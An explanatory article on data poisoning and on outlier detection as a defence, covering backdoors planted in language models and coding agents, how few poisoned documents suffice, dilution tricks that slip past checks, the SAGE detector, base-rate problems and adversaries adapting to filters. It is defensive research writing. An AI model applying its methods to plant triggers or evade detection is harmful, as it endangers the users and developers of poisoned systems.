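# Outlier detection as a defence against data poisoning and its assumptions about future attacks

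## What is data poisoning, and why might removing outliers stop it?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Developers usually collect this data from other people, as emails that users have marked as spam, captioned photographs, or hundreds of billions of words of public web text, and anyone who can add to such a source can add something harmful. A poisoned example (or simply poison) is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the model learns. One common defence treats poison as a kind of outlier. The defender removes training examples that seem out of place and trains the model on the rest.

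Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an attacker can sometimes add data to a training set just by opening a user account. They describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones, where ε is the poison fraction. In their experiments ε never exceeds 3%, since real attackers may control only a small part of the data. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which examples are poisoned, and has to train a model that still makes few errors. Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows a lot, including the clean data, the test examples and the defender's training procedure. Most real attackers would know less, but a defence is of little use if it works only against attackers who don't know about it.

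Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay among its real cases. Tay was meant to learn language from its users, and it learned offensive statements from them. In another case, extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labelled as Jewish baby strollers, to corrupt Google's image search.

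### Kinds of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants to raise the model's error across ordinary inputs, for example by making a spam filter misfile everybody's mail. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to fail only on particular inputs. Koh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to label every page from one website as real news without changing its other verdicts.

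A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave when an input contains a chosen trigger. A road-sign classifier might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker. For language models, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a backdoor to a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose whenever a particular phrase appears.

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct, whatever the attacker's goal. Checking the labels by hand would therefore not reveal the attack. For example, an attacker might very slightly alter a photograph of a dog and keep the label "dog", so that the trained model later mistakes one particular fish for a dog.

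Measuring a model's error on ordinary inputs reveals indiscriminate poisoning, but a targeted or backdoored model can score normally because the test is unlikely to contain the attacker's target or trigger. This is a good reason to look for the poison in the data before training.

### How little poison a language model needs

Research on poisoning large language models used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. If so, a larger corpus is harder to poison, since 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. The documents were meant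 to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a simple kind of backdoor. They measured how much perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable the output is) rose when the trigger was present, and counted an attack as successful if the rise was above 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

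Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours, such as gibberish or a switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining (the first, long stage on raw text) survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence that it can. Zhang poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest model still produced the attacker's command in roughly 92% of tests, and some effect remained when only 0.0005% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

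The 92% is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contained the command, according to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The share of individual responses containing the command could therefore be anywhere from about 3% (one in 32 for each successful prompt) to 92% (all 32). Even 3% would be a serious fault in software that acts on a user's machine many times a day.

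Post-training data can also be poisoned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team, covers coding agents and the post-training supply chain, in which developers take datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) from third parties. It warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer.

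A developer who downloads a poisoned dataset can at least search it for outliers, but one who downloads a poisoned model has no training data to filter, so no method of removing outliers can help. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied the second case, in which the attacker trains the model and publishes only the resulting checkpoint. The backdoored coding agents in the study carried out the attacker's action in up to 96.2% of triggered tests, and some scored better than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, which gives people a reason to download them.

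### Data sanitization

When the defender holds the training data, the standard procedure is data sanitization, which means removing suspicious examples before training the model. Koh and colleagues break it into four steps.

1. The defender fits a scoring rule to the whole training set, poison included. The rule gives each example, with features x and label y, an outlier score s(x, y) that expresses how unusual it looks. One simple rule computes the average μ of each class and scores an example by its distance from the average of its own class, s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖. Others use the distance to an example's nearest neighbours, or how badly a model fits it.
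2. The defender sets a threshold for each class, usually so that a fixed share of the class, say the highest-scoring 5%, lies above it.
3. The defender drops every example whose score exceeds the threshold.
4. The defender trains the model on the remainder.

Suppose a dataset has 500 spam emails and 500 legitimate ones, and an attacker adds 15 poisoned examples to each class. A threshold that removes 5% of each class drops about 26 examples from each. If the scoring rule ranks every poisoned example as more suspicious than every harmless one, this removes all 15 poisoned examples and 11 harmless ones from each class. But if the attacker puts all 30 poisoned examples in the spam class, the threshold still removes only about 26 examples from that class, so some poison remains even with a perfect ranking. The defender therefore has to guess how much poison there is and which class it is in,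 without knowing whether there is any.

Koh and colleagues give an intuition for why poison should get high outlier scores. Poison that looks just like the clean data would not change the model much. For example, an attacker who adds ordinary spam, correctly labelled as spam, has only supplied more training data. To change the model, the attacker needs examples that pull it somewhere the clean data does not, and if three poisoned examples are to outweigh a hundred clean ones, each must pull hard. So it seems that any poison strong enough to do harm would also be conspicuous enough to be removed.

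This intuition is reasonable but weaker than it sounds. Poison must differ from clean data in some way that matters to the model being trained, but the scoring rule measures a property the defender chose, which may not be the one that matters. The argument about outweighing clean examples also fits an indiscriminate attack much better than a backdoor. Clean data counteracts an attempt to raise the error on ordinary email, but it doesn't counteract a trigger that never occurs in it. This is plausibly part of why 250 poisoned documents can be enough in a corpus of any size.

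Poisoned data also varies greatly in how visibly it differs from ordinary data. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues each contained several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and even a crude filter for unpredictable text would probably catch many of them. According to 凤凰网, the malicious instructions in Zhang's experiments were placed in ordinary-looking material, such as the notes programmers attach to code changes. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned responses to secret prompts that never appeared in the training text, so a defender searching the text for those prompts would not find them.

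Scale adds a difficulty of its own. Suppose a detector has a detection rate d, the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and suppose the attack needs 250 documents to survive. If the detector's misses are random, the attacker has to plant 250/(1 − d) documents: 2,500 against a detection rate of 90%, and 25,000 against 99%. At the average length of the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues, 25,000 of them would make up about 0.016% of the text for the 13-billion-parameter model. For comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. A detection rate of 99% makes the attacker's work a hundred times larger, which is worth having, but it would not put the attack out of reach. (Planting on that scale might of course attract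 attention in other ways.)

The false positive rate, the share of clean examples that the detector wrongly flags, affects how hard it is to confirm which flagged documents are poisoned. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the same training text contains about 155 million of them. A false positive rate of 0.1% would then flag about 155,000 clean documents alongside at most 250 poisoned ones. A developer can tolerate losing that much text, but reading it all to find the poison would take far more work than discarding it, so confirmed examples of poison are likely to be scarce.

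### What the defender has to work with

How a defender can score examples depends on what the defender already knows about some of them. If no examples are labelled as clean or poisoned, the defender can only use unsupervised outlier detection, which scores examples by how far they are from the bulk of the data. Koh and colleagues study this situation. The weak point is the first of the four steps, because the defender computes the averages from data that the attacker has contributed to.

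A defender may instead have a trusted clean set, a few hundred or a few thousand examples that somebody has checked. If the defender fits the scoring rule to these alone, no amount of poison elsewhere in the data can shift it. But the rule still flags examples for being unusual, and a legitimate email in a rare dialect may lie further from the trusted examples than carefully designed poison does.

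In the remaining case, the defender has labelled examples of both clean and poisoned data, perhaps from a past attack that somebody investigated. This verified set allows supervised outlier detection, in which the defender trains a classifier on the labelled examples and applies it to everything else. Supervised detection is the main subject from here on. With it, the defender no longer has to guess which unusual features indicate poison. If past poison was unusual in its choice of words but normal in length, the classifier can learn to weigh the words and ignore the length, and text in the rare dialect may be kept.

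Training data is hard to label correctly as poisoned or clean, because whether an example does harm can depend on what else is in the training set. One way to check a suspicious batch is to train a model on that batch alone and see whether anything goes wrong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, built datasets that would pass this check. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples that all carried the same unusual prompt, the trigger. The model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, close to the rate without fine-tuning. When they mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt, so that poison made up only 20% of the set, the rate under the trigger rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model associates the bad behaviour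 with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger leads the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. The models were small and the datasets artificial.

Even if every label in a verified set is correct, its examples of poison come from past attacks. The defender wants to stop the next attack, and the next attacker can use different poison. When can examples of past poison protect against future poison?

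## How does a detector learn from labelled examples of poison?

With labelled examples, finding poison becomes an ordinary problem of classifying data as clean or poisoned. Koh and colleagues give the example of an online retailer that has already labelled some past transactions as fraudulent. Suppose the retailer wants to use its sales records to train another model, which might predict demand and which fraudulent records would distort. It can first train a classifier to tell fraudulent transactions from genuine ones, then remove every record the classifier flags as fraudulent before training the demand model.

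Hodge and Austin (2004), in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, describe supervised detection as modelling both normal and abnormal data, and give two conditions for it. The labelled examples need to cover both kinds of data well, because a classifier may misclassify an example from a region it has never seen. The data should also stay fairly stable, since the user has to rebuild most classifiers from scratch when it shifts.

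Both conditions can easily fail in the retailer's case. If all the labelled fraud involves stolen cards, the classifier has no examples of false refund claims to learn from. If genuine customers start sending more gifts to other people's addresses, a rule that used to pick out fraud will start flagging those gifts.

The labelled examples are pairs (x₁, g₁), …, (x_m, g_m), where x holds an example's features and g is 1 if the example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. Training looks for a function s(x), with values between 0 and 1, that is high on the poisoned examples and low on the clean ones. One of the simplest choices is logistic regression,

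s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

which has one weight in w for each feature. Training adjusts w and b to make the total penalty −Σ [gᵢ log s(xᵢ) + (1 − gᵢ) log(1 − s(xᵢ))] as small as possible. The penalty for an example grows without limit as s(x) approaches the wrong answer, so confident mistakes count heavily. In the retailer's data, a mismatch between billing and delivery address might get a large weight and the hour of purchase almost none.

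The defender then picks a threshold t and removes every example with s(x) ≥ t.

### Where to put the threshold

The right threshold depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the calculation. Let p be the probability that an example is poisoned, C_FP the cost of removing a clean example and C_FN the cost of keeping a poisoned one. Removing the example has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, and keeping it has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

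p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a fraudulent record does 19 times as much harm as losing a genuine one, the retailer should remove any record with at least a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Most classifiers default to a threshold of 50%, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

Ling and Sheng take the theory largely from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which applies it to a bank deciding whether to approve credit card payments. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20. Approving a payment of *a* dollars earns 2% of it if it is genuine and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02*a*)/(40 + 1.02*a*), which is about 0.23 for a $50 payment and 0.04 for a $1,000 payment. At these thresholds, the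 bank should refuse a $1,000 payment that is 95% likely to be genuine.

This scheme suits poison less well than fraud. The formula works only if p is an accurate probability, and many classifiers rank examples well but estimate probabilities poorly. Ling and Sheng describe a method that avoids this problem by trying different thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total cost, but it requires more labelled poison than most defenders have.

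The formula also assumes that each missed example does a fixed amount of harm, however many others are missed. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents achieved nothing and 250 were enough at every model size. A detector that missed 100 of those 250 documents would therefore have stopped the attack, while one that missed 240 might have made no useful difference. A defender who doesn't know how many poisoned examples an attack needs has some reason to set the threshold low and accept the loss of clean data.

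### Why two poisoned examples are too few for an ordinary classifier

Li, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, point out that labelled attacks are likely to be rarer and harder to collect than normal examples. A classifier trained on 990 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones can reach 99% accuracy by calling everything clean. Elkan proved how to correct for this kind of imbalance by giving the common class less weight in training. But Ling and Sheng treat imbalance and scarcity as different problems, and no reweighting helps a classifier that has too few poisoned examples to learn from. (Some defenders generate artificial poison to fill the gap.)

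*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) addresses an extreme version of the problem, in which the defender has only 22 verified images, 20 clean and 2 poisoned, and has to find about 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. Earlier defences that relied on checked examples used only clean ones, and needed from 100 to 10,000 of them. Han and colleagues argue that anyone who inspects data carefully enough to certify it as clean will probably find some poison too, and that discarding this poison throws away the more informative examples. Clean examples show only what is normal, so every departure from them looks suspect, whereas a confirmed poisoned example marks a particular region to search for more.

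An ordinary image classifier has millions of parameters, too many for 22 labels to determine. Training only a small classifier on top of a ready-made network doesn't solve the problem. If the network describes each image with 256 numbers, a linear classifier has 257 parameters. Unless the 22 points line up in some special way, it can separate them perfectly however they are labelled, even if somebody chose the two "poisoned" images at random. A perfect score on the verified set is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found a real difference between poisoned and clean images, and classifiers with perfect scores may disagree about most of the other 49,978 images.

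Fewer dimensions would make the boundary easier to learn, but clean-label poison differs from clean images only in small details, which a very short description might leave out.

### How SAGE works

SAGE avoids fitting any parameters to the verified set. It compares each image with the 22 verified ones and lets them vote.

1. The defender trains a feature extractor, a neural network that turns an image into 256 numbers, on CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs in 100 classes. These are not the images under suspicion, so the attacker has had no chance to tamper with them. In each round, the network receives 200 reference images whose classes it may use, two from each class, and 600 others whose classes it has to predict from their similarity to the references. Training on this task pushes images of the same class close together.
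2. The defender freezes the extractor and assembles the verified set G from the suspect training data. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it contains two clean images per class and two confirmed poisoned images.
3. For each remaining image i and each verified image j, the defender computes the cosine similarity sim(i, j), which is 1 if the two lists of 256 numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
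4. Each verified image votes with a weight that grows exponentially with its similarity. With gⱼ = 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, the score is

   ĝᵢ = Σ_{j∈G} e^(τ·sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σ_{j∈G} e^(τ·sim(i, j)).

5. The defender removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

The scale τ is learned along with the extractor. At τ = 0, every verified image has an equal vote, so every score is 2/22, or about 0.09. As τ grows, the nearest verified images increasingly determine the score. Training the extractor took Han and colleagues about half an hour on one graphics card, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

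In an invented example, τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 clean references and 0.9 to each of the 2 poisoned ones. Each poisoned reference then has e^(13 × 0.3), or about 49, times the weight of a clean one. The score is 2 × 49.4 / (2 × 49.4 + 20) ≈ 0.83, so the defender removes the image, although the clean references outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one. If the similarity to the poisoned references is only 0.7, each has less than four times the weight of a clean one, the score falls to about 0.27, and the defender keeps the image. With these reference counts, the defender removes an image when its similarity to the poisoned references exceeds its similarity to the clean ones by more than about 0.18.

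That margin depends heavily on τ. Han and colleagues report a learned value of about 13 in one comparison of design choices and about 3.5 in another, apparently for the same configuration. At 3.5, the first image would score 0.22 and stay in the training set, and the necessary margin would be 0.66. The examples here use the higher value.

Only two of the 20 clean references come from the poisoned class, but they can prevent the defender from removing clean pictures of that class. A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog, so a clean picture of a dog will be fairly similar to it. Suppose a clean dog picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the two clean dog references, 0.75 to the two poisoned ones and 0.4 to the 18 clean references from other classes. Its score is 0.33, so the defender keeps it. If all 20 clean references had come from other classes, its score would be 0.90 and the defender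 would wrongly remove it.

Han and colleagues found this effect when they compared balanced verified sets with sets whose clean images they drew at random. Two poisoned references were enough to find most of the poison with balanced sets, whereas random sets needed about five. Using random sets also removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 for balanced sets. The figures for balanced sets don't match the main results, which imply 347 to 506 clean removals for the same attacks, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is large either way.

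### How much poison SAGE found

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks called Feature Collision, Bullseye Polytope and Gradient Matching. In each, the attacker subtly alters images of one class so that the trained model puts a chosen test image into that class. The attacks poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Han and colleagues tested each attack with three limits on how much it could change an image, which made nine settings. The table gives the range across these settings, each averaged over 20 poisoned datasets. The attack success rate is the share of those datasets for which the model put the chosen image in the wrong class.

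| Defence | Poisoned images found (of 500) | Images removed in total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15–100% |
| SAGE | 480–500 | 769–995 | 0–5% |
| Deep k-NN | 19–219 | 205–406 | 0–20% |
| Meta-Sift | 24–105 | 1,000 | 15–60% |
| EPIC | 57–481 | 9,190–20,174 | 0–15% |

Deep k-NN flags an image whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and Han and colleagues had it discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. EPIC drops images that are isolated from the rest in their effect on training.

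In every setting, SAGE found at least 96% of the poison on average, while removing 1.5 to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35 and 51% of the removed images were clean. EPIC kept the attack success rate almost as low, but against Gradient Matching it removed around 40% of the data and still found fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned images.

The attack success rate is a poor measure of how much poison a detector has found. In one of the Bullseye Polytope settings, Deep k-NN found on average 176 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the success rate fell from 100% to zero. These attacks may need most of their poisoned images in place to work. If so, a low success rate still benefits the defender, even when the detector has missed much of the poison.

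The other defences in the table had no confirmed poison to work from. Han and colleagues did not compare SAGE with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 22 labels, so their results don't separate the contribution of the vote from that of the labels. The argument that an ordinary classifier would overfit is convincing in theory, but they could easily have tested it, for instance with logistic regression on the same 256 features.

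Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points compared with models trained without a defence. The largest losses came when Han and colleagues trained the model from scratch. The missing images probably don't explain those largest losses, because accuracy fell about as much in that setting with Deep k-NN, which removed fewer than 250 images.

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope had poisoned 250 of them, and SAGE found 126 on average, with wide variation between runs. It removed only 187 images in total, about a third of them clean. The attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but with 20 datasets that is a drop from six successes to two, which could easily be chance.

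The vote can find poison only if the extractor places it near other poison, but the extractor has learned to group images by what they depict. In Feature Collision, the attacker alters images so that a network's description of them moves towards its description of the target. In Bullseye Polytope, the altered images' descriptions surround the target's. Images altered for the same target plausibly end up resembling each other, which would explain why two are enough to find the rest. Han and colleagues acknowledge that more diverse poison might escape detection, but they did not test this.

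### Weaker results on backdoors

Han and colleagues also tried four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 1% of the training set poisoned. Narcissus uses a trigger optimised in advance. The three versions of Wicked Oddities add known triggers to carefully selected images. The attack success rate is now the share of 9,000 test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class when the trigger is present. The last row gives the accuracy on ordinary images.

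| | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93–95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 91–95% | 46–55% |

All four competing methods look for poison without any confirmed examples of it. Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and FLARE search a trained network's internal responses for a group of images that differs from the rest. Confusion Training deliberately mislabels some clean images during training, so that the model can fit little except the poison.

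On the three Wicked Oddities attacks, SAGE beat every method except FLARE, which discarded so much data that its model was wrong about half the time. On Narcissus, all four other methods stopped the attack better than SAGE did, though with lower accuracy. A backdoor that still works on 13 to 46% of triggered inputs is still dangerous, because an attacker can usually try more than once.

Backdoors are not hard to detect in general. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects them using 30 clean images per class and no labelled poison. It trains a classifier on the suspect data and reconstructs the classifier's internal representation of each image as a mixture of the representations of clean images from the same class. It then looks for a class in which the leftover differences share a common direction. Across twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, SCR found 99.7% of the poison on average,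 with a false positive rate of about 2%. Its average detection rate also exceeded 99.5% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

A direct comparison would be unfair to SAGE, since Yang and colleagues did not test Narcissus or Wicked Oddities and used 300 verified images for CIFAR-10 instead of 22. But a difference in design may also matter. SCR's classifier has trained on the poisoned data and has probably learned the backdoor, so a trigger should change its internal responses considerably. SAGE's extractor learned to recognise everyday objects from clean photographs, and nothing in that training would make a faint trigger stand out. If its features barely reflect what two labelled examples of poison have in common, those examples are of little use.

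### What happens when poison is rare

Half of the images that SAGE removed from CIFAR-10 were poisoned partly because poison was common there, at one image in a hundred. If π is the share of the data that is poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags about 248 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones, so only 2.4% of the flagged documents are poisoned. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 40,000.

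SAGE's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was between 0.6 and 1.0%. SAGE handles images, so this is only an illustration, but if a document detector had the same false positive rate, fewer than one in 200 of the documents it flagged would be poisoned.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same calculation for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. Even if the software catches all 20, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means that only about 2% of the alarms are real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention to them. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

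The rarity of poison also changes what a detector's score means. Han and colleagues describe the vote's result as an estimated probability of poison, but 2 of the 22 verified images are poisoned, a far higher share than in the data. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability when the proportions of the two classes differ between the labelled set and the data but the examples within each class look the same. The correction multiplies the odds of poison by the ratio of poisoned to clean examples in the data and divides them by the same ratio in the labelled set.

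A score of 0.83 corresponds to odds of about 4.9 to 1, and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples in the verified set is 0.1. After correcting for the actual share of poison, the probability that an example with this score is poisoned is about one in three if 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and about one in 800 if 250 of 10 million documents are. These figures are rough because SAGE's scores are not true probabilities, but they show why the same cut-off of 0.5 could work tolerably on CIFAR-10 and fail badly on web text.

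A defender who only deletes the flagged documents can tolerate the false positives. Labelling those documents to train a better detector, however, means reading about 41 of them for each poisoned one. That is tedious but possible, whereas reading documents at random would take 40,000 for each. The reader also has to recognise poison on sight, and a mistake puts a wrong label into the verified set. Han and colleagues cite a study by Yi Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that carried correct labels.

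## What does such a detector assume about future attacks?

Koh and colleagues describe a retailer that trains a classifier on labelled fraud. They object that in an adversarial setting nobody can assume future poison will look like past poison, and conclude that such classifiers are better suited to outliers caused by natural noise. Their argument rests on two premises, and they leave the first unstated.

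1. A classifier is reliable on new data only if the new data resemble its training data.
2. An attacker is free to send poison unlike any that came before.

It follows that success against labelled past poison gives no assurance of success against future poison.

The first premise is close to Hodge and Austin's condition that the labelled examples should cover the data well. If the classifier catches 96 of 100 labelled frauds that the retailer kept out of training, the retailer can expect it to catch roughly 96% of future fraud of the same kind, but can't assume the same rate for other kinds.

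The second premise needs a qualification, because attackers are limited to poison that damages the model. If all effective poison shared a visible property, a detector that had learned it would keep working. The argument therefore depends on how varied effective poison is, and the known attacks suggest that it varies widely. Souly and colleagues' documents contained random tokens, Feature Collision uses slightly altered photographs with correct labels, and the pictures of portable ovens were ordinary photographs with false labels. They have little in common except their effect on the model, which a detector can't observe by looking at one example at a time.

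Future poison may well resemble past poison, but the defender can't tell from the labelled examples whether it will.

Li and colleagues make a similar point, which applies even when an attacker does something new without having heard of the detector. They warn that a classifier trained on labelled anomalies may be good only at finding known ones. They argue that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so there will always be attacks for which nobody has labelled examples. They have an interest in this conclusion because they use it to motivate their own unsupervised defence, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that defence.

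Neither argument is much reason to doubt a false positive rate measured on past data. An attacker can't alter other customers' genuine purchases, so the rate should still hold for future data unless ordinary customers change their habits. The defender can therefore estimate in advance how much clean data the detector will discard, but not how much poison it will catch.

### The assumption and a bound on its failure

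Let P be the distribution of the labelled poison and Q the distribution of the poison that the detector will meet in future. The resemblance assumption is that Q is roughly the same as P. One way to make "roughly" precise is the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |Q(S) − P(S)|,

where P(S) is the share of past poison that belongs to the set S, and Q(S) is the share of future poison that does. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

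Now let M be the set of all examples that the detector would let through, meaning those with a score below the threshold. The miss rate, which is 1 minus the detection rate, is P(M) on past poison and Q(M) on future poison. Since M is one of the sets over which the distance takes its maximum, Q(M) − P(M) can't exceed TV(P, Q). Therefore

Q(M) ≤ P(M) + TV(P, Q).

If the detector misses 4% of past poison and the distance between past and future poison is 0.6, it may miss up to 64% of future poison. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant about 6,250 at a 4% miss rate, but only about 390 at 64%.

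Whether the miss rate rises that far depends on which attacks the detector misses. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who find out that one huge transaction is likely to attract attention, and switch to many small ones. Suppose that 96% of past frauds were large and 4% were small. After the switch, 36% are large and 64% are small, and within each group the frauds look as they did before. The distance is 0.6. Consider two detectors that each missed 4% of past frauds, one because it misses every small fraud and no large ones, the other because it misses 4% of each group. After the switch, the first misses 64% of frauds, while the second still misses 4%. The retailer could have told them apart by checking small frauds separately, but that is impossible for a type of fraud that has never occurred.

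The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If every new fraud involves a product that the retailer began selling this year, no new record matches an old one and the distance is 1. The bound then allows a miss rate of 100%, although a detector that relies on mismatched addresses might work as well as before. Comparing the distributions of the detector's scores instead of the records gives a bound that is at least as tight and often much tighter. But the defender can't calculate either bound before the attack, because both require Q. The bound is mainly useful for showing what a defender assumes by trusting the old miss rate.

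### Four strengths of the assumption

How strong an assumption the defender needs depends on which future poison the detector is meant to catch. The table lists versions of this assumption from least to most demanding.

| Version | What the labelled poison has to resemble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack | The rest of the poison in the same dataset | Finding 500 altered dog photographs with the help of two confirmed ones |
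| Same tool | Poison that the same software produces for another dataset or target | Recognising the output of a public poisoning tool from earlier samples |
| Known kind | Poison from a new method with a familiar goal | Recognising a backdoor with a faint overlaid pattern after training on backdoors with visible stickers |
| New kind | Poison from an attack with a different goal | Recognising falsely labelled photographs meant to raise the general error rate after training on backdoors |

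The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because people sort attacks by goal, while a detector works with features of individual examples. Two backdoors may produce examples with very different features, and a backdoor may produce examples much like those of a targeted attack if both alter images in similar ways.

SAGE, the voting method of Han and colleagues, needs only the same-attack version of the assumption, because its verified images come from the poisoned training set itself. If the confirmed poison is a random sample of all the poison in the dataset, P and Q are the same distribution, whatever the attacker did. SAGE can still fail if the poison is too varied for two examples to represent. Han and colleagues consider this a more fundamental weakness than attempts to fool the similarity calculation, because keeping the feature extractor secret would not help, although more varied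 poison would probably be less effective.

In practice, confirmed poison is unlikely to be a random sample of an attack's poison. The examples investigators find may be the most conspicuous ones, and the rest may look different. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments because they knew which images they had poisoned and could draw from all of them.

SAGE's detection rate of at least 96% on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence only about the same-attack version. To get the same protection for the next dataset, a defender first has to find new poison in it. A defender who reuses the old examples is relying on one of the other three versions, under which the next attacker has a chance to respond.

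### When the attacker moves after the defender

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this response as a game. The defender first trains a classifier. The attacker, who knows the classifier, then alters malicious examples to get them past it. Each change has a cost, and each malicious example that gets through brings a gain. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would work and makes them only if their total cost is below the gain. For example, a spammer won't disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it stops selling the product.

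The classifier in their experiments was a naive Bayes spam filter, a standard choice at the time. In its simplest form it gives each word a weight,

log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate email)],

and flags an email if the weights add up to more than a threshold. Words that are common in legitimate email have negative weights, so a spammer can lower the total by adding some of them.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. They simulated spammers who changed emails in three ways, with a limit on how much they could change. They built a second filter that anticipates these changes. For each email it receives, this filter works out which spam emails the spammer would have turned into that text and adds up their probabilities. The table gives the number of spam emails each filter missed when blocking a legitimate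 email counted as ten times as bad as letting spam through.

| Spammer's options | Missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Missed by the anticipating filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words with up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty extra words raised the ordinary filter's miss rate from about 20% to 100%. The bound implies that the distance between the old and new spam was at least 0.8.

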